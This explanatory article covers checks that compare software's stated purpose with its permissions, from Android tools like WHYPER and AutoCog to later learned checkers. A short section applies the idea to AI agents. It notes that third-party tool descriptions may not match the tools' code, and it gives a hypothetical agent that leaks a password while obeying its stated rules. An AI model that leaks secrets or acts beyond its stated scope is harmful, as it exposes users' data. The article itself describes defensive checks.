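# Checking consistency between stated purpose and requested capabilities in software and AI agents

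## What is compared when stated purpose is checked against access

Developers usually publish software with a description of what it is for and a separate list of the protected things it may use, such as a phone's contacts, its microphone or the network. In a computer security technique, a person or program compares the two and flags any access for which the description gives no reason. In 2013, Pandita, Xiao and colleagues published *WHYPER*, which described what they believed was the first attempt to automate this check for Android apps. Others have since applied the idea to AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out.

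The stated purpose is the software's job as described in a text written for users, reviewers or a model. A permission is a named right to use a protected resource. A capability is an action the software can carry out with the access it has, whether or not anyone declared it. Unexplained access is a permission or capability for which the stated purpose gives no reason.

Behind the loose word "access" lie several different facts about a program, and most confusion in this subject comes from swapping one for another. Together with the text, they make four things to compare:

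- the text: the stated purpose, for instance the description in an app store;
- the request: the permissions the developer declares, usually in a manifest, a file that other software can read;
- the grant: the permissions the program holds on a particular device at a particular moment;
- the code: what the program does when it runs.

### How Android grants access

Every Android app runs in a sandbox, where it can reach its own files and little else. If an app needs more access, its developer lists the required permissions in the app's manifest. Google sorts these permissions by risk in the Android Developers guide *Permissions on Android*. The system grants *normal* permissions, which pose very little risk to privacy, when the user installs the app. *Runtime* permissions, which Google also calls dangerous, cover things like location and contacts and require the user's consent. Two rarer types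 are *signature* permissions, which go only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines them, and *special* permissions, which cover powerful actions such as drawing over other apps.

Up to Android 5.1, users granted dangerous permissions when they installed or updated an app, and anyone who objected to one of them could only cancel. Android 6.0, released in 2015, replaced this with requests at run time, according to the Android Open Source Project's documentation. A user can now refuse an app access to contacts and still keep the app, or grant access and revoke it later.

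Google's Android Developers guide *Request runtime permissions* describes how an app requests a permission at run time. The developer first declares the permission in the manifest. The app waits until the user starts the feature that needs the permission, then checks whether it already has it. If it does not, the app may explain why it needs the permission before asking the system to display a permission dialog, which the app cannot customise. If the user denies the request, the app is supposed to continue without that feature.

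The permission dialog shows which permission the app requests but not why. Any explanation has to come from the developer, in the app or its description, so that text matters even on a phone that requires approval before every sensitive step.

The manifest therefore lists the most permissions an app can hold. Which of them it holds at a given time depends on what the user has granted and sometimes on how much time has passed. Since Android 11, a user can grant access to location, microphone or camera for one occasion only, and the system resets sensitive permissions on apps that have gone unused for a few months, according to Android Developers. A checker working in the app store, before the app is installed, can see only which permissions it could hold.

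An app cannot switch off Android's permission checks, because they run outside the app. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) found that a separate system process runs the checks, except for a few permissions, such as Internet access, which the Linux kernel enforces.

### One torch app and its disagreements

In an invented example, a torch app's one-line store description is "Turns your phone into a bright torch", but its manifest lists READ_CONTACTS, the permission to read the address book. An app doesn't need that permission to turn on the light. On Android 13 and later, it can turn on the torch and set its brightness without even the camera permission, because those functions never access the camera, according to the Android Open Source Project.

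Four things make six pairs, and each pair can disagree.

| Pair | The disagreement | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Text and request | The description covers light; the manifest lists contacts. | Unexplained access. The developer may have forgotten to describe a feature, made a mistake, or wanted the address book for something else. |
| Text and grant | The owner taps Allow, and the app can now read contacts for no stated reason. | The unexplained access has become a real exposure on that phone. |
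| Text and code | The code copies the address book to a server. | The description misleads by omission. |
| Request and grant | The owner taps Deny. | Nothing is wrong. The control worked, and the torch should still light. |
| Request and code | No line of the code reads contacts. | Over-declaration. The developer can delete the request and lose nothing. |
| Grant and code | The app holds access to contacts and has never used it. | Dormant access, which an attacker who finds a bug in the app could exploit. |

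Some of these can run the other way. If the code tries to read contacts but the manifest does not list them, the developer has under-declared. On Android the result is mostly just a broken app, because the system blocks the call. Where nothing enforces the declaration, the same mismatch is far more serious, because the program can do things that nobody reading its manifest would expect.

The torch app example resembles a real case. In 2013 the maker of Brightest Flashlight Free, an Android app with tens of millions of downloads, agreed to settle charges brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. The FTC alleged that the app sent users' precise location and a unique device identifier to third parties, including advertising networks, and that the privacy policy deceptively failed to disclose this. In the table's terms, that is a mismatch between text and code. It could not have been found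 from the manifest, which can show that an app may read the location but not where the data goes.

### Least privilege, and the two questions people ask about it

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task needs, so any excess is a fault. The principle is meant to limit the damage when programs fail. A torch app with no access to contacts cannot leak them, even if it is badly written or someone else takes control of it, and an investigator can rule it out after a leak. Felt and colleagues argued that needless permissions also train people to accept dangerous ones without thought.

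But "the access its task needs" is ambiguous, because "task" can mean what the code does or what the developer told people it would do.

Felt and colleagues took the first reading. They built a program, Stowaway, to find out whether the code of an Android app needs the permissions in its manifest. This was harder than it sounds, because nobody had a full list of which operations required which permission: the documentation for Android 2.2 gave requirements for 78 methods (the functions an app can call). So the team modified Android to log every permission check, ran automatically generated tests against the system's functions, and found 1,259 that triggered one. With that map in hand, Stowaway takes a compiled app apart, collects the protected operations in it, and looks up the permission for each. The total is the largest set of permissions the code could need. Anything in the manifest beyond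 that set is surplus:

surplus = permissions requested − permissions the code could need

The team ran Stowaway automatically on 900 apps, and it flagged 323 of them (35.8%) as overprivileged. Among the flagged apps whose code the tool could fully resolve, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer, which the researchers took as a sign that developers were confused rather than seeking extra access. Some developers had picked permissions because the names sounded right, or had left one in after testing. Of the apps that requested CAMERA without needing it, 81% contained code that opens the phone's own camera app to take the picture, and only the camera app needs the permission for that. Felt and colleagues acknowledged that some developers might over-request on purpose, since Android would not automatically install an update that asked for more permissions than the last version.

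Pandita and colleagues asked whether an app's description gives a user any reason to expect a permission the app requests. They left it to tools like Stowaway to check whether the code needs that permission.

An app can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose an app for taking and decorating photographs requests CAMERA but takes the pictures by opening the default camera app. Its description explains the permission, but its code doesn't need it. Now suppose the torch app copies the address book to a server. Stowaway would not flag READ_CONTACTS, because the code needs it. A spying app can pass the code test as long as it uses every permission it requests. Only the comparison with the description would expose the torch app, because the description never mentions contacts.

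The text test also has a large blind spot, because it does not check whether a described feature exists. If the torch developer adds the sentence "Flashes when one of your contacts calls," the permission has an explanation, even if the app does no such thing. Pandita and colleagues stated that their system does not try to detect such lies. Catching them requires comparing the text with the code directly, which is more work than either test alone.

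### Counting right and wrong alarms

Any such checker makes mistakes, which can be measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that the checker was right to flag. Recall is the share of items it should flag that it does flag.

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all true cases

Felt and colleagues measured Stowaway's precision on 40 randomly chosen apps. Stowaway flagged 42 permissions as unnecessary. The team read the code by hand, confirming 39 and rejecting 3, so precision was 39/42, or about 93%. They did not measure how many unnecessary permissions Stowaway missed, so its recall is unknown. If it had missed 11, for example, there would have been 50 unnecessary permissions in total, and recall would have been 39/50, or 78%.

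Stowaway may have missed some unneeded permissions, because it counts a permission as needed even if the code that uses it can never run. It also had trouble with apps that choose which function to call only while running, and in 105 of the 900 apps it could not determine where such calls led. It flagged 53% of those apps for unneeded permissions, compared with roughly a third of the rest, and the researchers suspected that false alarms accounted for part of the difference.

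A checker with low precision raises so many false alarms that developers stop reading them, while one with low recall leaves people believing that an app is clean when it isn't. Studies also differ in whether they count permissions, sentences in a description or whole apps, so two systems that both report 80% precision may be measuring different things.

### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer gives the model a system prompt, the standing instructions that set its role and limits, and connects it to tools, which are pieces of code that search the web, read a file or send an email. The model normally receives a description of each tool rather than its code. The description gives the tool's name, its input format and some text about what it does. To use a tool, the model writes a request. A surrounding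 program authorises or refuses the request, either by a fixed rule or by asking the user. If the request is authorised, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

Many agent tools come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets servers offer tools to agents, so a developer can add someone else's calendar or database tools along with the descriptions that person wrote. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows when a task calls for it.

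An agent has the same four things as the torch app, but they are spread across more places. The stated purpose appears in the system prompt for the agent as a whole and in a separate description for each tool or skill. The list of connected tools serves as the request. The grant is whatever the surrounding program authorises, plus any passwords and file access the tools already have. The code includes the code of the tools, which may not match their descriptions, a mismatch researchers call a description-code inconsistency. This can mislead the model as well as human readers, because the model uses the descriptions to choose tools. A skill's author may also declare fewer tools than the skill can actually access.

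Barke and Murali (2026) argue in *Agents as Software* that agents are difficult to check because an agent's "program" no longer sits in one body of source code, and part of it may change during a run as the agent revises its own memory, plans and instructions. Rules about behaviour may not be enough either. In their example, a developer requires an agent to read an email before replying, and to reply only if the sender's address accepts replies. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has broken neither rule, because neither covers passwords. Barke and Murali suggest "capability permissions" as one remedy. The developer states that the agent may only read and answer email, and a system enforcing that limit can flag the leak as out of scope. This is least privilege again, and it works only if the limit fits the agent's job.

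Setting that limit is a task for the developer, who has the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the list of granted capabilities available while writing the agent. The question in the following cases is whether an authoring-time check, run before release, can compare them reliably enough to be worth running. The Android researchers had an easier problem because their permissions came from a fixed list, with 134 in Android 2.2, and the operating system enforced every one that mattered. For an agent, the stated purpose and the capabilities may both be described in prose, some of it written by people the developer doesn't know.

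## WHYPER and the search for a sentence that explains each permission

WHYPER takes an app's store description and one permission, and searches the description for a sentence that explains why the app needs that permission. It marks the sentence if it finds one. Otherwise, the app has unexplained access and someone should investigate.

Pandita and colleagues meant WHYPER to sit between the app store and the people who install apps. In 2013 Apple had its staff inspect apps before publication, while Google showed users the permission list and assumed they could tell whether it was appropriate. WHYPER could help store staff or users. A store could highlight the sentence that explains each permission, or warn users when there is none, and it could email the developers of existing apps whose descriptions fell short. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Mobile Application Security via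 Bridging User Expectations and Application Behaviors*, also wanted to help security analysts, who have to pick out the dangerous apps in a very large market, and to give developers feedback so that they could improve their apps. The feedback to developers comes closest to an authoring-time check, but the team did not test it.

### One sentence, stage by stage

The running example in the WHYPER paper is the sentence "Also you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS". A human reader can see why such an app might request access to the address book, although the word "contacts" never appears. WHYPER makes the same connection in four stages.

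**Splitting.** A preprocessor cuts the description into sentences. Full stops don't reliably mark where sentences end, because they also appear in decimals, ellipses and abbreviations, and many developers list features with stars, dashes or card-suit symbols instead of writing sentences. The preprocessor looks up known abbreviations, treats bullets as boundaries and breaks up long lists. It also joins names such as "Google maps" into single units so that later stages don't analyse the words separately. The yoga sentence has none of these complications, so it is unchanged.

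WHYPER parses each sentence with the Stanford Parser, an existing program that labels each word with its part of speech and its relation to other words. WHYPER co-author Tao Xie shows the result for the yoga sentence in his slides *Text Analytics for Mobile App Security and Beyond*. "Share" is a verb with "you" as its subject and "exercise" as its object. The parser attaches "friends" through "to" and "Email" through "via", joins "SMS" to "Email" with "and", and labels "your" as a possessive.

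WHYPER turns these relations into a tree that amounts to an expression in first-order logic, a notation for stating how things are related. The leaves of the tree are things, and every other node is a predicate, an action or relation that connects the nodes below it. For example, "share" connects "you" and "yoga exercise". In order, the nodes of the whole tree are "you", "share", "yoga exercise", "to", "you", "owned", "friends", "via", "email", "and" and "SMS". WHYPER adds "owned" to represent the possessive in "your friends" and drops "also", "can" and "the".

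WHYPER then matches the tree against a semantic graph of the permission. The graph maps the resource the permission protects, the smaller resources inside it, and the actions an app can perform on each.

The graph comes from Android's API documents, the reference pages that list the classes and methods a programmer can use. For READ_CONTACTS, the relevant class is ContactsContract.Contacts, so the main resource is "contacts", with "address book" as a synonym. The class has a variable for email, so "email" is a subordinate resource in the graph, along with number, location, birthday and anniversary. Actions such as insert, update and delete come from the names of operations, and the procedure is repeated for each subordinate resource. Pandita and colleagues reasoned that most phone apps were thin layers over the system's functions, so the vocabulary of the API documents would cover most of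 what the apps did.

It is less clear how much of this was automatic. The WHYPER paper claims in its introduction that a program can generate the graph for some permissions, but later says the procedure "can be potentially automated". *AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014), which describes a system that learns the link between text and permissions from many apps, reports that WHYPER's extraction involved manual selection.

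With the graph in hand, the yoga sentence goes through these steps:

1. WHYPER looks for a leaf that contains "contact" or a synonym. There isn't one.
2. It moves to the subordinate resources and finds that "email" matches a leaf.
3. It climbs from that leaf towards the root of the tree, comparing the predicates it meets with the actions that the graph lists for email.
4. It reaches "share". WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, rates "share" as close to "send", which is one of the listed actions. WHYPER marks the sentence as an explanation for READ_CONTACTS.

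If no subordinate resource had matched, the search would have stopped there. WHYPER searches only one level down because each further level would add more false matches.

WHYPER reaches the right answer through the word "email", because an email address is one field of a contact record and sharing resembles sending. A person would more likely point to "friends", since friends are the people in an address book. By WHYPER's logic, an invented sentence like "Send your receipt by email" should also count as a reason to read the address book, though an app could email a receipt to its own user without opening the address book.

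Even for the yoga app, the match shows only that the app might need the permission. As with the camera, an app can open the phone's own address book and let the user pick a friend without holding the permission.

### Why not search for keywords?

For comparison, the team built a much simpler checker that searched the description for words connected with the permission. For contacts, the keywords were "contact", "data", "number", "name" and "email"; for the calendar, "calendar", "event", "date", "month", "day" and "year"; and for the microphone, "record", "audio", "voice", "capture" and "microphone".

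One description in the sample asked users to "contact me if there is a bad translation". Keyword search accepts this as a reason to read the address book. WHYPER rejects it because it looks for resources only among the leaves of its tree, where "contact" is an action performed on "me". Another app offered "learning numbers". WHYPER finds a candidate resource in this phrase, because a phone number is part of a contact record, but its graph does not list "learning" as an action an app can perform on a phone number. A third description gave the address of the "Checkmark Calendar" web site, which WHYPER recognised as a name.

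Keyword search can also miss a sentence that implies an action without naming the resource. The paper and Xie's slides both illustrate this with the yoga sentence. The example is odd because the keyword list in the team's evaluation included "email", so keyword search would have caught the sentence too. Consistent with this, WHYPER's advantage over keyword search came almost entirely from rejecting irrelevant sentences rather than finding relevant ones.

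### The 2013 evaluation

The team started with a January 2012 snapshot of the top 500 free apps in each Google Play category, 16,001 in all. Of these, 2,327 requested at least one of the permissions READ_CONTACTS, READ_CALENDAR and RECORD_AUDIO. The team drew 200 apps at random for each permission and discarded those without an English description, which left 581 descriptions containing 9,953 sentences.

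Three of the authors labelled the sentences by hand, and at least two read each one. They counted a sentence as explaining a permission if at least two agreed that it did. They found 763 such sentences, about one in thirteen.

WHYPER marked 751 sentences as explaining a permission and was right about 622 of them, a precision of 82.8%. It missed 141 of the 763 sentences that did explain one, so its recall was 81.5%. The paper calls these figures averages over the three permissions, but they are calculated from the combined counts for all three. A summary paragraph later in the paper gives 80.1% and 78.6%, which do not fit the counts. The paper also reports an accuracy of 97.3%, but so few sentences explain a permission that a program that marked nothing would score 92.3%.

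The next table shows the results for each permission. The WHYPER columns are calculated from the paper's counts, and the keyword columns from the differences it reports between the two methods.

| Permission | WHYPER precision | WHYPER recall | Keyword precision | Keyword recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 91% | 79% | 41% | 78% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 84% | 85% | 44% | 84% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 75% | 80% | 38% | 86% |

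More than half of the sentences the keyword search flagged were irrelevant. For contacts, it flagged 265 sentences that did not explain the permission, compared with 18 for WHYPER. But for the microphone, it missed fewer explanations than WHYPER did.

The comparison somewhat overstates WHYPER's advantage, because the keyword list was crude and included words like "data", "name" and "day", which turn up in almost any description. A team at Waseda University later chose keywords by analysing app descriptions and used them in ACODE, which combines a keyword classifier with an analysis of the app's code. According to the review *Android Security using NLP Techniques* (2021), ACODE beat WHYPER's keyword baseline and performed about as well as WHYPER. Grammar may therefore matter less than the WHYPER paper suggests when the keywords are well chosen.

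### What WHYPER got wrong

WHYPER wrongly accepted most of these sentences because it matched verbs incorrectly. "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" does not require the microphone, since the recordings already exist. WHYPER correctly identified "recordings" as a resource and "turn" as the action. But its WordNet-based similarity measure rated "turn" as 93.3% similar to "start", and starting a recording is a listed action. The team suggested replacing the general dictionary with subject-specific ones.

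Some misses came from gaps in the graph. WHYPER missed "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle", for example. It found "mic" but no matching action, because no API document lists blowing as something one does to a microphone.

To see how much such gaps mattered, the team looked through the missed microphone sentences and added two pairs to the graph: "microphone" with "blow into", and "call" with "record". Recall for RECORD_AUDIO went from 6.6 percentage points below the keyword search to 0.6 above it, a gain of about 18 sentences, and precision did not fall. The team was right to leave this gain out of its main results, because it had picked the pairs after seeing the sentences they needed to catch. The experiment shows that known gaps can be fixed with little work, but not how many gaps a new batch of descriptions would reveal. Three years later, *User Expectations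 in Mobile App Security* (Xie, 2016) used the ringtone and candle sentences as its examples of the remaining challenges.

Other errors began in the grammar stage. Programs of the time labelled about 97% of words correctly in well-written news articles. At that rate, if errors were independent, a sentence as long as the yoga example would have every word labelled correctly only about two times in three, and app descriptions are rarely as tidy as news. One description of a pregnancy calendar had so many badly punctuated clauses that the parser could not process them correctly. In another, the preprocessor joined a list of voice commands into one very long sentence, and WHYPER missed the "Add reminder" inside it.

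Pandita and colleagues expected better language software to remove many of these errors. Their scores reflect the parser and word database they had in 2013 and don't show how well a language model would do on the same sentences. Researchers have since used language models for this kind of reading. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model extracts the developer's explanation of a permission from a screenshot of the app, and an agent then assesses whether the wording is specific, easy to understand and free of pressure.

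### From sentences to warnings about apps

WHYPER's precision of 82.8% is the share of sentences it accepted as explanations that did explain the permission. A user or reviewer gets a warning about an app when WHYPER finds no explanation anywhere in the description, so this figure does not measure how many warnings would be right.

A false positive in classifying sentences can therefore become a false negative in warning about apps, and vice versa. If WHYPER wrongly accepts the ringtone sentence and the description offers no other explanation, the app gets no warning when it should. If WHYPER misses the candle sentence, an honest app gets a false alarm, unless some other sentence explains the microphone. The paper reports that 109 of the 581 apps had at least one wrongly accepted sentence and 86 had at least one missed sentence. Neither number measures how many warnings were wrong, because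 missing one explanation causes no false alarm when WHYPER finds another.

The AutoCog study makes it possible to work this out. Qu and colleagues ran WHYPER again on the same three permissions, with the original team's published labels, but scored each description as a whole. The share of right warnings is then:

share of right warnings = descriptions rightly flagged ÷ all descriptions flagged

| Permission | Descriptions flagged | Rightly flagged | Share of right warnings | Precision on sentences |
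|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 92 | 73 | 79% | 91% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 102 | 95 | 93% | 84% |
| RECORD_AUDIO | 85 | 62 | 73% | 75% |
| All three | 279 | 230 | 82% | 83% |

The totals are close only by coincidence. WHYPER was most precise on sentences about contacts, yet about one in five of its warnings about contacts was wrong. Its calendar warnings were much more reliable, although it did worse on calendar sentences.

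The share of warnings that are right also depends on how many descriptions lack an explanation. In this sample, 264 of 585 (45%) lacked one. WHYPER flagged 87% of those, along with 15% of the descriptions that did explain the permission. If a store used WHYPER to get developers to write better descriptions, perhaps only 100 of every 1,000 apps would lack an explanation. With the same error rates, WHYPER would flag 87 of those 100 apps and about 137 of the other 900. Only 39% of its warnings would then be right, so the warnings would have become less reliable as the descriptions improved.

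A warning that counts as correct here means only that human readers could not find an explanation either. *Revisiting the Description-to-Behavior Fidelity in Android applications* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that Google Play limits the length of descriptions, so even an honest developer cannot mention everything an app does.

### Permissions that descriptions rarely mention

WHYPER covers the permissions for contacts, calendar and microphone because users know what these are and have reason to care about them. A developer who wants access to them can fairly be expected to say why. The paper suggests that permissions for text messages, phone calls, call logs and browser history would work about as well.

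No developer would think to mention low-level permissions, such as checking the state of the network before downloading a file or making the phone vibrate, in a description aimed at customers. A checker that required a sentence for each would flag nearly every app that used them. Internet access has a similar problem. Almost all apps use it, so its absence from a description means very little, and the team expected a semantic graph for it to be largely ineffective.

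Location and phone identifiers pose a different problem. Users do understand location, but earlier research had found that many apps passed on location and identifiers without telling anyone. Pandita and colleagues expected WHYPER to flag a great many of these apps, and they advised stores to start with other permissions and see how developers responded. Those flags might well have been justified. The torch app in the FTC case sent out both kinds of data, so a store that followed the advice would have put off checking the permission that mattered most in that case. The team did want developers to explain such access eventually, even when the reason was advertising.

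WHYPER can also do badly on permissions that users easily understand. Qu and colleagues applied its method to further permissions, building the graphs themselves and checking their understanding of the method with the WHYPER team. WHYPER recognised only 36% of the descriptions that explained the camera permission, and only 19% of those that explained writing to external storage. Qu's team had a competing system, but the reason they give is convincing. Developers write that their app can scan a barcode or save a photo, but Android's API documents for those permissions do not use such phrases. The storage documents, for example, deal with managing downloads.

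### A description that lies

WHYPER was meant primarily to find privacy problems in "relatively benign applications" whose developers had left something out of the description. The team defended its decision not to look for lies by arguing that a false explanation would look out of place to a person reading the description, and that a store could remove the app for making the false claim.

The first part of that defence is weak, because the torch developer's invented line about flashing when a contact calls would not seem strange to most readers.

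Developers sometimes add popular words to a description to improve its position in search results, and WHYPER offers some protection against this simpler trick. A keyword search would accept "contacts, calendar, voice" as an explanation for three permissions. WHYPER requires an action as well as a resource, so a bare list should fail.

WHYPER cannot detect an app that abuses a permission its stated purpose justifies. A voice-notes app that also eavesdrops on its owner does not need to lie in its description, because taking voice notes explains the microphone permission.

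## AutoCog and later systems that learn the link from many apps

WHYPER took its vocabulary from Android's API documents, which lack many of the phrases developers use. In 2014 Qu and colleagues introduced AutoCog, which instead uses thousands of store descriptions and the permissions each app requests to learn which phrases tend to accompany which permission. If most apps that offer to scan barcodes request the camera, AutoCog treats "scan barcodes" as an explanation for that request.

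Qu and colleagues collected 37,845 apps from Google Play in August 2013 to train and test the system. They did not have to label the training apps by hand, because the apps' permission lists served as the labels.

### How "deposit check" came to explain the camera

One of the word pairs AutoCog learned for the camera is "deposit" with "check". Banking apps let customers deposit a check by photographing it, so the pair is good evidence that an app needs the camera, although neither word refers to photography.

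AutoCog splits a description into sentences and parses them with the same parser as WHYPER. It then pairs each noun phrase with the verbs, possessives and other nouns connected to it in the sentence. For example, the invented sentence "Deposit a check from home" yields the pair "deposit" and "check". AutoCog uses pairs because nouns alone can be misleading. One developer explained that an app had to see which other apps were running, since the user might be in "another app like Google Maps". This explanation mentions Google Maps but gives no reason to track the user's location.

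Different developers describe the same function in different words, so AutoCog measures how close two phrases are in meaning. It uses Explicit Semantic Analysis, which treats every Wikipedia article as a concept. The method turns a phrase into a list of numbers, one per article, showing how prominent the phrase's words are in that article. It then compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. "Map" and "interactive map" score 0.89. AutoCog considers only noun phrases that occur in more than 15 descriptions and groups those that score above 0.67.

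The next step is to find the noun phrases that go with a permission. A raw count would favour words like "game" that turn up everywhere, so AutoCog calculates how much a phrase raises the chance that an app requests the permission:

gain = (share of apps with the phrase that request the permission − share of all apps that request it) ÷ share of all apps that request it

About 17% of the apps in the dataset requested the camera. If 68% of the apps that mentioned barcodes requested it, the gain for "barcode" would be (68 − 17) ÷ 17, or 3. If 17% of the apps that mentioned games requested it, the gain for "game" would be zero, however many apps mentioned games.

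AutoCog also calculates the gain in the other direction, which is how much more common the phrase is among apps that request the permission than among all apps. It combines the two gains with a harmonic mean. The gains differ only because AutoCog counts related phrases as fractions. For example, a description with "interactive map" but no plain "map" adds 0.89 to the count for "map". AutoCog keeps the 500 best noun phrases for each permission.

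AutoCog then adds back the verbs and other words that the nouns were paired with. For the camera, it keeps a pair, such as "deposit" and "check", if more than three descriptions contain it and more than 80% of those apps request the camera.

To check a new description, AutoCog compares each pair in the text with the pairs it has learned for the permission. A sentence counts as an explanation if the nouns score above 0.67 for relatedness and their partners score above 0.8. If no sentence qualifies, AutoCog reports the permission as questionable.

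### The test against WHYPER

Qu and colleagues tested AutoCog on 1,785 descriptions covering 11 permissions. They used the published labels for WHYPER's three permissions. For each of the other eight, they drew 150 apps and had three people outside the team read the descriptions. They counted a description as explaining the permission if at least two readers could infer the permission from a sentence in it.

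AutoCog's precision was 92.6% and its recall 92.0%, compared with 85.5% and 66.5% for WHYPER. The WHYPER figures leave out the permission to start an app when the phone is switched on, because Android has no documented functions for it from which to build a graph. For the other ten permissions, the paper's counts give these results:

| Permissions | AutoCog precision | AutoCog recall | WHYPER precision | WHYPER recall |
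|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts (read), calendar, microphone | 94% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| Seven others | 92% | 92% | 82% | 52% |

AutoCog did better on both groups, but most of the gap in recall comes from permissions that the WHYPER paper had not covered. AutoCog's warnings that a description lacked an explanation were correct 94% of the time, compared with 77% for WHYPER.

These results may slightly overstate AutoCog's performance. Qu and colleagues chose the two final cut-offs by trying different values, apparently on the test descriptions, and keeping the best. They also dropped three permissions that developers rarely explain. Readers had found an explanation for listing running apps in 2% of the sampled descriptions, for reading the call log in 6%, and for making phone calls in 10%.

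AutoCog and WHYPER make different mistakes. AutoCog learned from other apps to associate "blow" with "mic", so it caught the candle sentence that WHYPER had missed. But WHYPER rejected "Set recordings as ringtone" as a reason to use the microphone, while AutoCog wrongly accepted it because enough apps that mention recordings also request the microphone.

In a survey of another 45,811 apps, taken from Google Play in May 2014, AutoCog found that only 9.1% had no questionable permissions among the 11. Some of its flags must be false. At 92% recall, an app that properly explains four permissions would have about a 28% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. The low figure is still plausible, because about 80% of apps in the 2013 collection requested permission to write to external storage, and readers found a reason for it in only 39% of the descriptions they checked.

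A store that showed these warnings to customers would warn them about nine apps in ten. Developers are a more promising audience, and Qu and colleagues suggested that they use AutoCog to get early feedback on their descriptions. AutoCog checked an app in less than 4.5 seconds.

### Neural networks

The next systems replaced counted pairs with neural networks, which learn their own internal representation of a text. *AC-Net*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2019), predicts several permissions from a single sentence. It reads the sentence word by word and carries a memory of the earlier words forward. The researchers built a new dataset from 1,415 popular apps, and the network learns from human labels on nearly 25,000 sentences, covering 11 groups of permissions. They reported an improvement of more than 24.5% over the previous best method.

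Researchers usually score AC-Net and its successors with two measures that cover every possible cut-off. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sentence that explains a permission's use above a randomly chosen sentence that doesn't. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as the cut-off loosens and recall rises. For the microphone, AC-Net reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 but a PR-AUC of only 0.50. Only 1.3% of the sentences explain microphone use, so even a low rate of false alarms produces as many wrong flags as right ones.

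User reviews might supply reasons for a permission that a developer left out. Alecakir, Kabukcu and colleagues, in *Discovering Inconsistencies between Requested Permissions and Application Metadata by using Deep Learning*, added up to three of the most useful reviews when a description gave too little evidence. ROC-AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.69 for the contacts permission but fell from 0.65 to 0.51 for storage, about as good as guessing.

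In *Attention*, Alecakir, Can and Sen used an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each word. On single sentences, their model did about as well as AC-Net. A second version also weights the sentences and judges the description as a whole. Its PR-AUC was 0.93 for the calendar and 0.83 for contacts, compared with 0.84 for both when using only the highest-scoring sentence.

Their error analysis is more informative than the averages. In a test of 2,472 sentences on contacts, the sentence model found 68 of the 87 explanations and wrongly flagged 53 other sentences. Its precision was therefore 56%, although its ROC-AUC was 0.98. Some of the errors were in the labels. For example, annotators had marked a sentence about buying furniture with Android Pay as an explanation for contacts, so the model's correct output was scored as an error. Cevik, Altiparmak and colleagues, some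 of them from the same research group, later reported that the recurrent and attention models did poorly on some apps.

Feichtner and Gruber (2020) at Graz University of Technology returned to unlabelled data in *Understanding Privacy Awareness in Android App Descriptions Using Deep Learning*, using nearly 78,000 descriptions. Their network detects informative phrases of one to three words anywhere in the text and scores each of nine permission groups from 0 to 100%. To show which words produced a score, they used LIME, which deletes words at random and records how the score changes.

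One case was AndroMedia, a video editor that requested access to storage, location, the microphone and the phone. The network scored storage at 90%, based on words like "export" and "files", but location at only 1%. The description gave no reason for a video editor to need the user's location, so the low score was a useful warning.

Feichtner and Gruber measured whether the network predicted the permissions that apps request, so that warning would count as a mistake in the published precision and recall. Precision ranged from 55% for the calendar to 93% for storage. Average recall was 56%, but some of the misses must be requests that developers had failed to explain, which a checker should find.

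*Enhancing Fidelity of Description in Android Apps With Category-Based Common Permissions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses functions that developers leave out of app descriptions because customers take them for granted. For example, a social network app usually needs the camera, even if its description doesn't mention photographs. The method infers these missing functions from the permissions common in the app's category. This should reduce false alarms on honest apps, but it also treats any request common in the category as legitimate by default.

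### Large language models

In 2025, Tamrakar tested language models already trained on large amounts of text, including GPT-4o and the smaller BERT family, in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Permission Fidelity Analysis from Android Application Descriptions*. Some models received no examples of the task, while others were fine-tuned (trained further) on the AC-Net data. The fine-tuned models matched the best earlier results and, with extra machine-generated training text, clearly beat the baselines.

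Tamrakar also tried using only 250 annotated samples. GPT-4o paraphrased them, and fine-tuning on the enlarged set improved performance by more than 50%. That matters for new kinds of software, for which nobody has yet labelled thousands of descriptions. But a higher score on the AC-Net data means closer agreement with its labels, including the one about furniture.

*Quantifying Privacy Risk of Mobile Apps as Textual Entailment Using Language Models* (2025) treats the task as deciding whether an app's description implies that the app needs a permission. The model receives the app's description and Google Play's short description of the permission, so unlike AutoCog and AC-Net, it can in principle judge a permission that did not exist when it was trained.

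The data came from 216,711 apps collected in January 2023. Student helpers labelled up to 600 requests for each of 38 permissions, after practice rounds and discussion with the author and two research assistants. For many permissions, nearly all the labels were the same. Apps that do not request a permission don't work as negative examples, because a description can justify access to the camera, for example, even if the developer never asked for it.

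The study compared BERT with three related models and tried several ways to correct for the imbalanced labels. Its author concluded that performance "remains far from ideal". These models are small by current standards, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither study establishes how well a late-2026 model would do.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The microphone is the permission that researchers have tested most consistently, and its scores are still not comparable:

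| System and test | What it judges | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHYPER, original test | Sentences | Human label | Precision 75%, recall 80% |
| WHYPER, rerun by Qu and colleagues | Descriptions | Human label | Precision 91%, recall 82% |
| AutoCog | Descriptions | Human label | Precision 92%, recall 91% |
| Graz network | Descriptions | The app requests the permission | Precision 83%, recall 64% |
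| AC-Net | Sentences | Human label | PR-AUC 0.50 |
| Attention model, AC-Net data | Sentences | Human label | PR-AUC 0.50 |
| Attention model, DesRe data | Sentences | Human label, following Android's guide | PR-AUC 0.81 |

WHYPER's precision rises by 16 points between the first two rows, although only the unit of scoring has changed.

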